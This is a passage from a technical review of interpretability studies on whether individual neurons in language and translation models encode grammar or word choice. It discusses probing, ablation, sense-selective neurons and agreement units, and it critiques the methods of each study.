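| Word and meaning | She works at a **bank** |
| Word only | We fished from the **bank** |
| Meaning only | The **lender** raised its rates |
| Neither | The **kettle** boiled |

In all nine models, average overlap decreased from each condition in the table to the next. Two uses of "bank" with unrelated meanings had more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning.

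The paper summarises this with a ratio, which is the overlap for "word only" minus the overlap for "meaning only", divided by the difference in overlap between the first and last conditions. If a shared word adds w to the overlap and a shared meaning adds m, the ratio is (w − m)/(w + m). In GPT-2, a small early language model, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. A shared word therefore added about 6.7 times as much overlap as a shared meaning in the first layer and about 1.8 times as much in the last.

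Much of this overlap may come from the input. Both uses of "bank" start with the same embedding, which stays in the residual stream and reaches the neurons of every layer. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the embeddings don't fully explain the effect, because the ratio is higher in GPT-2's first layer (0.735) than in the embeddings alone (0.713). But that difference is small, and the ratios in all later layers are lower than both.

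The overlap can mislead an analyst. A neuron that responds only to the word "bank" can fire in sentences about loans and rivers, and so seem to combine two unrelated concepts. Similarly, neurons that respond only to "was" or "by" can fire for two different passives and seem to share a structural role. The sentence pairs of Patel and colleagues also have this problem.

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for neurons that distinguish a word's meanings. For each neuron, they divided the difference between its average activations for two meanings by the spread of its activations within each meaning. If a neuron averages 1.5 for the financial "bank" and 0.5 for the river bank, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for each, it scores 2.5. They called neurons that scored above 2 sense-selective, and fairly active neurons that scored below 0.5 sense-blind.

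Fewer than 1 per cent of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective, and some of these may have passed the threshold by chance. The corpus had 5 to 15 sentences for each meaning. If activations were normally distributed and no neuron had a preference, about 1.3 per cent of neurons would still score above the threshold of 2 with five sentences per meaning, and about 0.03 per cent with ten. The sentences also differ in topic, so a neuron that responds to finance in general would count as selective for "bank".

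Sense-blind neurons are not necessarily word neurons. "Bank" is a singular noun in both of its meanings, so a neuron that responds to singular nouns would be classified as sense-blind even if its role were grammatical.

To test whether the classification matters for the output, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons per group with their average values at the target word. They did this for 53 words with two meanings each, A and B, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when the model predicts the text less well:

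| Neurons ablated | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The first two rows form a double dissociation between the two meanings. The evidence is much stronger for B than for A, because ablating random neurons changed the perplexity for A by 0.64, more than ablating the neurons selective for A did. Ablating sense-blind neurons affected the two meanings only slightly more equally than ablating random ones, so the sense-blind group has no clear special effect here. In another test on GPT-2, removing sense-selective neurons lowered the model's 73 per cent accuracy in distinguishing meanings by 8 percentage points, while removing sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one.

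The effect seems to be weaker in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the next-token distribution three to five times as much as ablating the other groups. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the distribution only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

An English-German model needs to distinguish the meanings of "bank" to translate it as "Bank" or "Ufer" (the bank of a river). Distinguishing meanings comes before lexical choice in the narrow sense, which is choosing between words that can both be correct, such as "Haus" and "Gebäude" for the same building. Ait Hou and Hwa also did not measure grammar, so neurons that help a model tell the two meanings apart could contribute just as much to agreement or word order.

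## Predicting linguistic properties from neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa compared each neuron's activations for two meanings of the same word. A probe extends this comparison to whole categories, such as all verbs, and to many neurons at once. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) proposed ranking neurons with a probe and tried this on translation models that were LSTMs, not transformers. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and passes a vector from each position to the next. The study's "neurons" are the entries of these vectors, not feed-forward neurons or residual dimensions.

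### How a probe ranks neurons

Dalvi and colleagues ran the encoder of a trained translation model on 20,000 sentences and recorded every neuron's activation at every word. Standard taggers labelled each word, for example as a noun or a verb. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict the label lᵢ of word i from its activations zᵢ, by minimising

−Σ log P(lᵢ|zᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

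Here θ holds one weight for each pair of neuron and label. The first term grows when the classifier gives the right label a low probability. The other two terms penalise the absolute values and the squares of the weights. The absolute penalty pushes most weights towards zero, and the squared penalty spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information. For example, if two neurons carry the same signal and the classifier needs a total weight of 1, the absolute penalty is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. But the sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.5 when they share the weight equally, so both stay in the ranking.

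The researchers rank the neurons for a label by the absolute size of their weights, then take neurons from the top until they reach a chosen share of the total. Suppose four neurons have weights of 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for "verb". Their absolute values add up to 2.0, so the first neuron covers 45 per cent and the first two cover 75 per cent. A threshold of 25 per cent would therefore select only the first neuron, while a threshold of 75 per cent would select the first two.

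Dalvi and colleagues checked the rankings by keeping only selected neurons in the classifier's input and setting the rest to zero. With every neuron, the classifier correctly identified the part of speech of 93.5 per cent of English words. Its accuracy fell to 69.8 per cent with only the top tenth of the ranking, and to 15.8 per cent with only the bottom tenth. But a new classifier trained on the bottom tenth alone reached 80.6 per cent, so neurons that the original classifier didn't need can still carry information about part of speech.

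### Few neurons for months, dozens for verbs

The researchers then counted the neurons that made up a quarter of each label's weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. Question adverbs such as "where" and the end-of-sentence marker needed fewer than ten, and names of months needed only a couple. Some neurons had recognisable patterns. One had high positive values on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and negative values on past-tense ones. Another responded most to names of months, although "presidential" was also among its top ten words.

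Dalvi and colleagues conclude that open word classes are spread across more neurons than closed ones. Class size could explain this without any difference between grammar and vocabulary. A few neurons that detect particular words are enough to recognise the twelve months or the handful of question adverbs, whereas verbs number in the thousands. A small set of neurons for a grammatical category may therefore be a small set of word detectors.

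The accuracy figures also suggest that the probe needs little beyond the identity of the word. Giving every English word its most frequent part of speech, without looking at the sentence, is right 91.6 per cent of the time, 1.9 percentage points less than the probe. For French word forms, this rule beat the probe on the translation model by 89.5 to 88.0 per cent. A better test of structure would use words that are nouns as often as verbs, such as "supports" in "The supports broke" and "She supports them". The word alone would not help the probe choose between noun and verb, so it would have to rely on neurons that reflect the word's role in the sentence.

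### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons without any labels. They trained several models for the same task on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They assumed that separate models would all learn the most important properties. Patel and colleagues took their ModelCorr measure from this line of work. An LSTM has no fixed positional encoding to distort the correlations, so any neuron that tracks position must have learned to.

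Setting the top 50 neurons in the cross-model ranking (2.5 per cent of the total) to zero lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Removing the neurons that the probe ranked highest for part of speech or word meaning did less damage than removing the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing the bottom. The neurons that best predict a label are therefore not the ones translation depends on most.

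*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, by an overlapping team, studied the cross-model method in more detail. Bau and colleagues trained 18 LSTM models, three each from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish and English itself. Zeroing the top tenth of the 500 neurons in an encoder's last layer lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 for the bottom tenth.

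Many of the top neurons tracked position. In one English-Spanish model, a word's position explained 92 per cent of the variance of one top neuron, and the word's identity explained 94 per cent of the variance of another. Which property was more common among the top neurons depended on the ranking method. When the researchers looked for neurons with a close counterpart in every other model, position better explained eight of the top ten. When they looked for neurons they could reconstruct from all the neurons of another model, word identity better explained seven of the top ten. They infer that networks often spread word identity over several neurons but can represent position with a few.

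Some neurons had a more grammatical pattern. In an English-Arabic model, the neuron that best predicted tense was mostly positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including the irregular "held". It also responded weakly to nouns such as "videos", presumably because of the final "s". Models that copied English instead of translating it had much weaker counterparts of this neuron, which suggests that the networks learn tense because translation requires it. Noun phrases are closer to sentence structure than tense is, and every translation model had a neuron that could classify words as beginning, inside or outside a noun phrase with 64 to 79 per cent accuracy.

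Bau and colleagues then tried to control the output. They took the neurons that best predicted a property of the translated word and changed their values at the source word before decoding. A change counted as a success if the corresponding word in the translation had the intended property:

| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
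| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The figures for number and gender are the best the researchers achieved, and changing more neurons did not help. The researchers suggest that these properties are spread across more neurons than tense is.

Spanish grammar offers another explanation for gender. A noun such as "cuestiones" (questions) is always feminine, so the model can make it masculine only by choosing another noun. When the researchers changed a "gender neuron", one translation went from "Cuestiones relativas a la información" to "Temas relativos a la información", with the adjective becoming masculine to agree with the new noun. The researchers' success measure counts this the same way as a changed verb ending, so it cannot separate control over grammar from control over vocabulary.

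### Where a transformer translates words

In *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020) measured layer by layer where word choice happens in an English-German transformer of the original base design. They froze the trained model and took one layer's output vectors. They then trained a small matrix to convert these vectors into a form that the model's own frozen output classifier could use to predict German tokens.

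For the decoder, the test is simply whether a layer's vector already predicts the next token. Encoder vectors follow the English order, so the researchers had to match them with German tokens. They used a weighted average of the decoder's own attention patterns to do this. Accuracy rose through both halves of the model, but very differently:

| After layer | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 40.7% | 13.7% |
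| 1 | 41.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 26.1% |
| 3 | 45.5% | 34.1% |
| 4 | 47.1% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 48.4% | 66.1% |
| 6 | 49.2% | 70.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the encoder already translates words and that the early decoder layers contribute surprisingly little. A Czech-English model showed the same pattern, so the many word pieces that English and German share cannot fully explain it.

However, the two columns measure different things. The encoder test receives the alignment, which identifies the source words that matter for each German token. The decoder has only the previous German words at its first layer and must still find the relevant source words. A randomly initialised encoder with the same alignment reached 23.7 per cent accuracy, so the alignment and the trained matrix could account for almost half of the encoder's final score.

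In a further experiment, the researchers produced translations without the alignment by sending the encoder's output straight to the classifier, which produced German tokens in English order. This output scored 48.6 on BLEU-1, which counts only single words, compared with 62.0 for the full model. On ordinary BLEU, it scored 13.5 compared with 33.3. The encoder thus supplies many of the right words, but the decoder is still needed to arrange them. Reporting both scores would also make the neuron removals in the LSTM studies easier to interpret. If removing position neurons lowered BLEU much more than BLEU-1, the damage would mainly be to word order.

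These results make the fourth and fifth decoder layers a better place than the last to start looking for neurons involved in word choice. Accuracy rises by 32 percentage points across those two layers and by only 4.7 in the sixth. Many word choices may already be settled before the last layer, the only one that Ruiz Wilson examined. Much of layer 4's contribution comes from attention, since bypassing encoder-decoder attention there lowered accuracy from 55.0 to 35.3 per cent. Xu and colleagues did not bypass the feed-forward layers, so their results don't show how much the feed-forward neurons contribute.

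In the encoder, too, the embedding for "building" may already favour "Gebäude", its most common translation, and later neurons might change this only when the context calls for "Haus". Such cases would hardly affect overall accuracy. Researchers could instead track the difference between the scores of "Haus" and "Gebäude" from layer to layer, then look for neurons where it changes most. The trained matrices would help, because researchers can use them to project the output weights of neurons below the last layer.

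Neurons for sentence structure may be in different layers from neurons for word choice. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied a probe with the same two penalties to transformer language models and found more word-level neurons in lower layers and more syntax-level neurons in higher layers. The work covered here includes no equivalent ranking for a translation decoder. The order could well be different there, because the decoder must determine a structure before it selects the next word.

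### Information that a model does not use

A probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested how much this limitation matters for neuron rankings. They studied M-BERT and XLM-R, multilingual language models trained to fill in hidden words. In each of three layers, they ranked the 768 residual dimensions by relevance to properties such as number, gender and tense.

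They compared three rankings of dimensions. The first came from the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues. The second came from a probe that assumes each dimension's values follow a bell curve and adds the most useful dimension at each step. The third used no probe and ranked dimensions by how much each one's average value differed between categories, such as singular and plural words.

Combining each probe with the other rankings revealed a flaw in the usual evaluation, which is that high accuracy can come from a good classifier rather than from well-chosen neurons. In some cases the bell-curve probe was more accurate with a random or reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. The bell-curve probe was also better at learning labels that the researchers had assigned to words at random, which suggests that it partly memorises which word has which label.

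To find out which dimensions the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed them and looked at the predicted words. Zeroing had little effect. In most cases they could zero about 400 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing errors. Shifting the dimensions from one average towards another, much as Patel and colleagues did for voice, had a much larger effect. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions produced the wrong word in 49 per cent of cases, and the same word with a different gender in 37 per cent. When they zeroed 50 dimensions from the same ranking, the figures were 1 and 0 per cent.

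The ranking made without a probe was usually the most effective for these shifts in M-BERT, although it did worse than the others at predicting labels. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. This weakens claims that depend on probe accuracy alone, but probe rankings are still useful. Shifting the top dimensions in each of the three rankings changed the output more than shifting random ones, and the tense results in translation show that a model can use what a probe finds.

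Antverg and Belinkov's experiment tests only a limited sense of "used", because they did not hide any words and the model mostly had to reproduce a word it could already see. Their shifts show that the dimensions affect the form of the word it produces. Choosing a form that agrees with another word is harder, and a translation decoder has to do so without seeing the correct form.

Their measure would still be very useful in translation, because it checks separately whether a word's dictionary form and its grammatical value have changed. Changing "nahm" to "nimmt" changes only the tense, while changing it to "holte" changes only the verb. A neuron that mostly caused the first kind of change would be a good candidate for a grammatical role, and one that mostly caused the second would be a candidate for lexical choice. A change between "cuestiones" and "temas" would no longer count as a purely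 grammatical success.

### Syntactic probes and word meaning

Labels such as "verb" and "plural" describe single words. To study relations between words, researchers have trained probes to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The sailor dropped a cup", both "sailor" and "cup" attach to "dropped", so they are two steps apart. If words i and j have vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the structural probe learns a matrix B that makes the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) approximate the number of steps between the two words. The probe uses the whole vectors and does not rank neurons, but a ranking derived from it would have the same weaknesses.

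These probes may rely on meaning, since someone who knows that sailors drop cups can guess much of a sentence's syntax tree from its words alone. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) checked this with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on Jabberwocky (nonsense-word) versions of similar sentences, which keep the same trees.

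All the probes did worse. For a second type of probe, which learns to predict whole trees, the share of correct links found fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. On the structural probe, BERT's lead over a simple guess based on sentence length shrank by 53 per cent and RoBERTa's by 77 per cent. GPT-2 fell slightly behind a rule that links every word to its neighbour. But meaning did not account for all of the probes' success. With the tree-predicting probe, BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than word vectors that contained no information about the rest of the sentence.

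Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The problem may lie in the probes, whose training data contained no invented words, and they recommend adding sentences with such words. They also point out that the task is easier than full parsing because it ignores the direction and type of each link. This leaves only 125 possible trees for a five-word sentence, and some are much more common than others.

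In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) reassessed these probes with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT, using ordinary text and 80,000 artificial sentences that vary one factor at a time. The distance between two words had a large effect on accuracy. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the link between subject and verb by about 40 percentage points once the words were three positions apart. Deeply nested structures were also difficult. In phrases like "The keys to the cabinet are", the probe tended to attach the verb to the nearer noun as well as to its subject, more often when that noun also agreed with the verb.

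A word's predictability made almost no difference. This need not contradict the Jabberwocky result, even though invented words are extremely unpredictable, because they also lack the familiar embedding and known grammatical uses that an unexpected real word has. A model may therefore cope with "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" and still struggle with "The tarben yipped a lev".

The probes still recovered syntactic links far better than distances between raw activations did. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the bias towards nearby words comes partly from training data in which most linked words are neighbours. The models may also encode syntax in a way that a linear probe distorts, or sometimes fail to encode it. A researcher who ranks neurons without varying the distance between related words could therefore mistake neurons that track closeness for neurons that track structure.

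### Grammatical neurons shared across languages

If a neuron predicts plural in several languages, it is less likely to be responding to particular words, because the words differ between languages. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) looked for such overlap across 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories in M-BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. For each language and category, they picked the 50 most informative residual dimensions in the last layer. No dictionary form appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

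On average, two languages shared about ten of their top 50 dimensions for a category, whereas random sets of 50 from M-BERT's 768 would share about three. The overlap was statistically significant in 40 to 74 per cent of language pairs for number, depending on the model, but in no more than 7 per cent for mood. Categories with more possible values generally had less overlap, and related languages had more.

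Spelling may still explain part of this. Antverg and Belinkov found that Spanish and French share 70 of their top 100 dimensions for number in M-BERT's layer 7, compared with 13 expected by chance. Both languages write most plurals with a final "s", and splitting the data by dictionary form does not remove shared endings. The overlap also depends on how the dimensions are ranked. The 70 comes from the method without a probe, whereas the bell-curve probe rarely selected the same dimensions across languages.

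Causal evidence is harder to obtain. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) measured how neurons affect agreement and found that models that predict the next word share syntax-sensitive neurons across languages. But *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) notes that interventions on neurons often disturb unrelated concepts, so it is hard to confirm that a shared neuron has one shared role.

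Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, though for attention heads rather than neurons. They prompted language models in 29 languages to conjugate a verb, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the pronoun, and copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token, so that only the ending changed. Across languages that conjugate verbs, the same heads tended to restore the right ending. English resembled these languages more in the third person singular, the only form where its regular verbs take an ending, than in other forms.

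This design separates grammar from lexical choice much better than the gender test in the LSTM models, and it would also work for feed-forward neurons. In a multilingual translation model, a researcher could keep the verb fixed, change the subject's number, and check whether the same decoder neurons restore the right ending in German, Spanish and Russian. Russian uses a different script and different endings, so neurons that restored the right ending in all three languages would be unlikely to depend on particular tokens.

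## Switching neurons off and measuring what breaks

Four studies from 2025 used ablation to test whether language models need certain units for grammar. In each, removing a small share of the units damaged grammar more than removing the same number of random units. But none measured word choice separately, so the same units could matter just as much for choosing words.

### Clamping the negative half of a neuron

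The ReLU turns every negative number into zero, but many recent language models use a smooth function instead, such as the SiLU, z/(1 + e^(−z)). The SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −3 into −0.14, so a neuron can pass on differences between negative inputs. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use these differences.

The researchers ran each model on Wikipedia text and recorded the input to every neuron's non-linearity, the product x·k, at every token. They rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then measured their Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve, which is roughly how far the values would have to move, on average, to form that curve. A neuron with bell-shaped values scores close to zero, while one with half its values at −1 and half at +1 would score about 0.54. Neurons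 with high scores tend to give very different values to similar inputs. The score is calculated without using grammar, so selecting neurons by it did not favour grammatical neurons from the start.

The researchers clamped negative inputs to zero for the top 1 per cent of neurons in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. A clamped neuron works normally when its input is positive and adds nothing when its input is negative.

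Random neurons are a weak control because the high-scoring neurons may matter more for everything. Kong and colleagues therefore added a control matched for perplexity. They clamped more and more of the lowest-scoring neurons in each layer until perplexity had risen as much as it did when they clamped the top 1 per cent. This took about 40 per cent of the neurons in Llama, 50 per cent in Mistral and 20 per cent in Qwen.

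They tested grammar with two sets of English minimal pairs. BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 phenomena. TSE has about 350,000 pairs but covers only subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and words such as "ever", which normally need a negative context. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Eight other tasks tested science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. Accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points, with the eight tasks averaged:

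| Model | Neurons clamped | TSE | BLiMP | Eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Top 1% | −29.2 | −3.7 | −3.9 |
| Llama | Bottom 40% | +1.5 | +0.3 | −10.6 |
| Mistral | Top 1% | −30.0 | −5.4 | −1.0 |
| Mistral | Bottom 50% | +2.6 | −0.5 | −8.1 |
| Qwen | Top 1% | −6.2 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Qwen | Bottom 20% | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.7 |

Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation between syntax and other abilities. In Llama, clamping the top neurons raised error on the other tasks by about 4 percentage points, and the control ablation raised it by about 11, but only clamping the top neurons damaged grammar. Mistral shows the same pattern, but in Qwen the two ablations did about the same damage to the other tasks overall, and each did more harm on four of the eight.

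The large effect is also limited to TSE, where Llama and Mistral dropped almost to the level of guessing. On BLiMP, which covers far more of English grammar, the losses were 2 to 5 points. The clamped neurons may therefore be essential for a few constructions and matter little for most others. Clamping them only in Llama's first four layers raised the error on words such as "ever" by 20 per cent.

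The eight other tasks don't measure word choice, because a model can lose scientific knowledge and still choose words well. The closest measure is how well Llama predicted different types of words in ordinary text. Compared with the perplexity-matched control, clamping the top neurons made determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles harder to predict, but not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

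This is some evidence that the neurons affect grammar more than vocabulary. But the researchers first subtracted the average difference over all words, so the comparison shows only which word classes were affected more than average. It also doesn't show why the model gave a word like "the" a low probability. The model may have given determiners in general a low probability, or it may have given them a high one but favored "a".

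Some of the high-scoring neurons also look lexical. In the second layer of another model, Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues found a neuron that separates "and" from various other tokens, as well as neurons for numerals, determiners and past-tense verbs. The "and" neuron may be a token detector like those Voita and colleagues found in the lower half of OPT. Removing it would damage coordination, but only because coordination needs that word.

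Kong and colleagues attribute the damage specifically to the loss of negative inputs. However, clamping the positive inputs of the same neurons raised perplexity even more, and the researchers report no grammar scores for that version, so grammar may depend on both positive and negative inputs. Clamping negative inputs would also have no effect on the original translation transformer, because its ReLU already outputs zero for them. A researcher would have to remove whole neurons from that model instead.

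### Agreement and the units it shares

Kong and colleagues selected neurons with a score that ignores grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) instead searched seven language models for the units that respond most to each of BLiMP's 67 phenomena. These units are residual dimensions, not feed-forward neurons.

For each phenomenon, they recorded the absolute value of every unit at the last token of each sentence. They then compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences using Welch's t-statistic:

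t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the mean of a group, s its standard deviation and n the number of sentences. Suppose a unit averages 1.10 on 500 grammatical sentences and 1.00 on 500 ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. Its t is about 3.2, although the two groups overlap almost completely. The researchers kept the 1 per cent of units with the highest t, or 860 of the 86,016 in Llama-3.2-3B.

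They chose the units on half of the sentence pairs, set them to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy on the phenomenon fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Average drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
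| Falcon3-3B | 5.28 |
| GPT2-XL | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.76 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop would be only 3.9 points. How much more damage the selected units cause than random ones also depends on the method. When the researchers removed 5 per cent of the units, accuracy fell by 15.17 points for the selected units and 12.72 for random ones. When they set 1 per cent of the units to an average value instead of zero, it fell by 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones. This average was a single number calculated across all units in all layers, so it could be far from a particular unit's usual value. Still, in both versions the drop for random units was more than 70 per cent as large as the drop for the selected ones.

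Kryvosheieva and colleagues also report each ablation's effect only on the phenomenon they used to choose the units. Removing the subject-verb agreement units might therefore harm the model's handling of ellipsis, or its prediction of nouns, just as much. Gemma's large drop could mean that its grammatical units are highly specialised, or that the ablation damaged the whole model.

The evidence about which phenomena share units is stronger. When the researchers split the sentences for one phenomenon into two halves and selected units from each half, the two sets overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent. When they assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random, the overlap was about 1 per cent. The selection therefore finds units that respond consistently to something in the sentences.

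Different tests of agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these books") shared 69 per cent of their units on average, compared with 40 per cent for tests of subject-verb agreement and 23 per cent for tests of agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to. These three kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of their units with one another and 6 to 8 per cent with other phenomena. Tests of quantifiers shared few units even with one another, as did tests of irregular word forms. No unit was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general syntax unit, at least among individual residual dimensions.

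Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether the agreement units respond to changes in individual words. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, then selected units that distinguished the original sentences from the changed ones. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. This is less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, so they conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax.

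But the 13 per cent overlap is larger than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. This may be because breaking agreement also changes a word, for example from "horses" to "horse". Some of the shared units may respond to any noun that fits its context badly. The comparison is useful because it includes words, but it shows only which units respond. The researchers did not remove the agreement units and test whether the model still chose the right nouns and verbs.

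Measuring at the last token adds another difficulty. In "Carl cures that horses", the error occurs before the sentence ends, so a unit that responds at the last token may detect the error without helping the model choose "those". A translation decoder has to make that choice before the sentence is finished.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared languages in Gemma. The units for subject-verb agreement overlapped by 10 per cent between English and Russian, and by 2 per cent between English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more of these units. Since languages with similar syntax are often related, shared words and endings could explain part of this pattern. The English-Russian overlap is harder to explain that way because the scripts differ, but it is also small.

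### Hierarchical and linear grammars

A grammar can arrange words by their relations or simply by their positions. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* compares the two in six models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The hierarchical grammars are ordinary active sentences, passives and subordinate clauses. The linear grammars follow rules that no human language is known to use, such as putting "doesn't" in a fixed position or reversing the order of the words:

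| Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: active | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Hierarchical: passive | a chapter is read by a woman | a chapter is read by woman a |
| Linear: negation | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Linear: reversal | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman |

There were 18 grammars in total, three of each kind in each of English, Italian and Japanese. The researchers showed a model ten labelled examples from one grammar and asked it whether another sentence followed the rule. They then looked for the units that most affected its preference for the right answer over the wrong one. These units were coordinates of the output vectors of attention and feed-forward blocks, so each feed-forward unit combined contributions from many neurons.

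To save computing time, the researchers estimated each unit's effect without actually changing its value, much as Xie and colleagues had done in translation. They took the difference between the unit's values on a sentence and on its partner, then multiplied it by the rate at which the preference changes with the unit's value. This estimates the effect of swapping the two values, not of setting the unit to zero.

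The top 1 per cent of units overlapped much more between two hierarchical grammars than between a hierarchical and a linear one. For the ablation, the researchers combined the top units of the hierarchical grammars into one set and those of the linear grammars into another. The linear set was about twice as large because the linear grammars shared few units. The researchers therefore kept only its strongest units, matching the size of the hierarchical set in every layer. They then replaced each unit's value with its average at each token position.

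On hierarchical grammars, removing the hierarchical set lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the linear set in all three languages. On linear grammars, the two ablations did not differ significantly (p = 0.73 for English, 0.33 for Italian and 0.06 for Japanese). The result is therefore a single dissociation, and it may have arisen only because accuracy on hierarchical grammars had further to fall. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got at least 92 per cent right on every English hierarchical grammar, but only 55 per cent on reversed sentences, where guessing would score 50. Halving the linear set may also have left intact some units that individual linear grammars needed.

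Even before the ablation, models judged hierarchical grammars more accurately than linear ones in English and Italian, but the difference was not significant in Japanese. Llama 3.1 70B scored 99 per cent on two of the three linear Japanese grammars. The selective effects of ablation were also less consistent in Japanese. The researchers suggest that the models saw less Japanese in training. Their smallest model and Llama 2 showed no clear selectivity, so specialisation may increase with the amount of data or the size of the model.

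To test whether the units respond only to familiar text, the researchers replaced the English nouns and verbs with invented ones, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle". Removing the units chosen on real English hierarchical sentences still lowered accuracy on hierarchical sentences with invented words, and did so more than removing the linear units. For linear grammars with invented words, there was again no significant difference. The units don't seem to depend on the meanings of the nouns and verbs.

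However, the invented sentences keep "a" and "the". In every hierarchical grammar, the researchers made the ungrammatical examples by swapping the last two words, so each ungrammatical English sentence ends in an article. A model could solve all three English grammars, with real or invented words, by checking whether the last word is "a" or "the". The Italian sentences allow the same shortcut, and the ungrammatical Japanese ones end in a particle that cannot end a sentence. Units that detect a function word at the end of a sentence could therefore explain the overlap between hierarchical grammars without analyzing hierarchy. Putting the errors in the middle of the sentence would remove the shortcut.

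The models also output only "yes" or "no", so the ablations could not have revealed an effect on word choice. The researchers note that they tested the units only on grammaticality judgments. The same units may play no part when a model generates a sentence.

### Changing the category of the next word

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, measured what a model produces next. They studied feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B, which has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. They used unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus that call for a noun, a verb, an adjective or an adverb. To make sure that only one category fitted, they had another language model complete each sentence ten times, and kept the sentence only if all ten next words and the original word had the same category.

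For every sentence, the researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the prediction. They scaled the neuron's value from zero to its actual value in ten steps, averaged the rate at which the prediction's probability changed, and multiplied this average by the actual value. They kept the top 5 per cent of neurons in each layer, then selected the 100 that appeared most often for each word category.

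A chi-squared test removed neurons that appeared about equally often for all categories, relative to the number of sentences in each:

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

Here O is how often a neuron appeared for a category and E is how often it would appear if it had no preference. Suppose a neuron appears for 240 sentences, with expected counts of 100 for verbs, 100 for nouns, 25 for adjectives and 15 for adverbs. If the actual counts are 130, 80, 20 and 10, χ² is 15.7, well above the threshold of 7.8. The neuron passes, although it appears for verbs only 1.3 times as often as expected and still appears for 80 nouns. A neuron that passes the test has some preference, but it may serve more than one category.

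In total, 5,228 of 458,752 neurons passed. Saki Norouzi and colleagues switched all of them off together and counted how often the next word changed its category:

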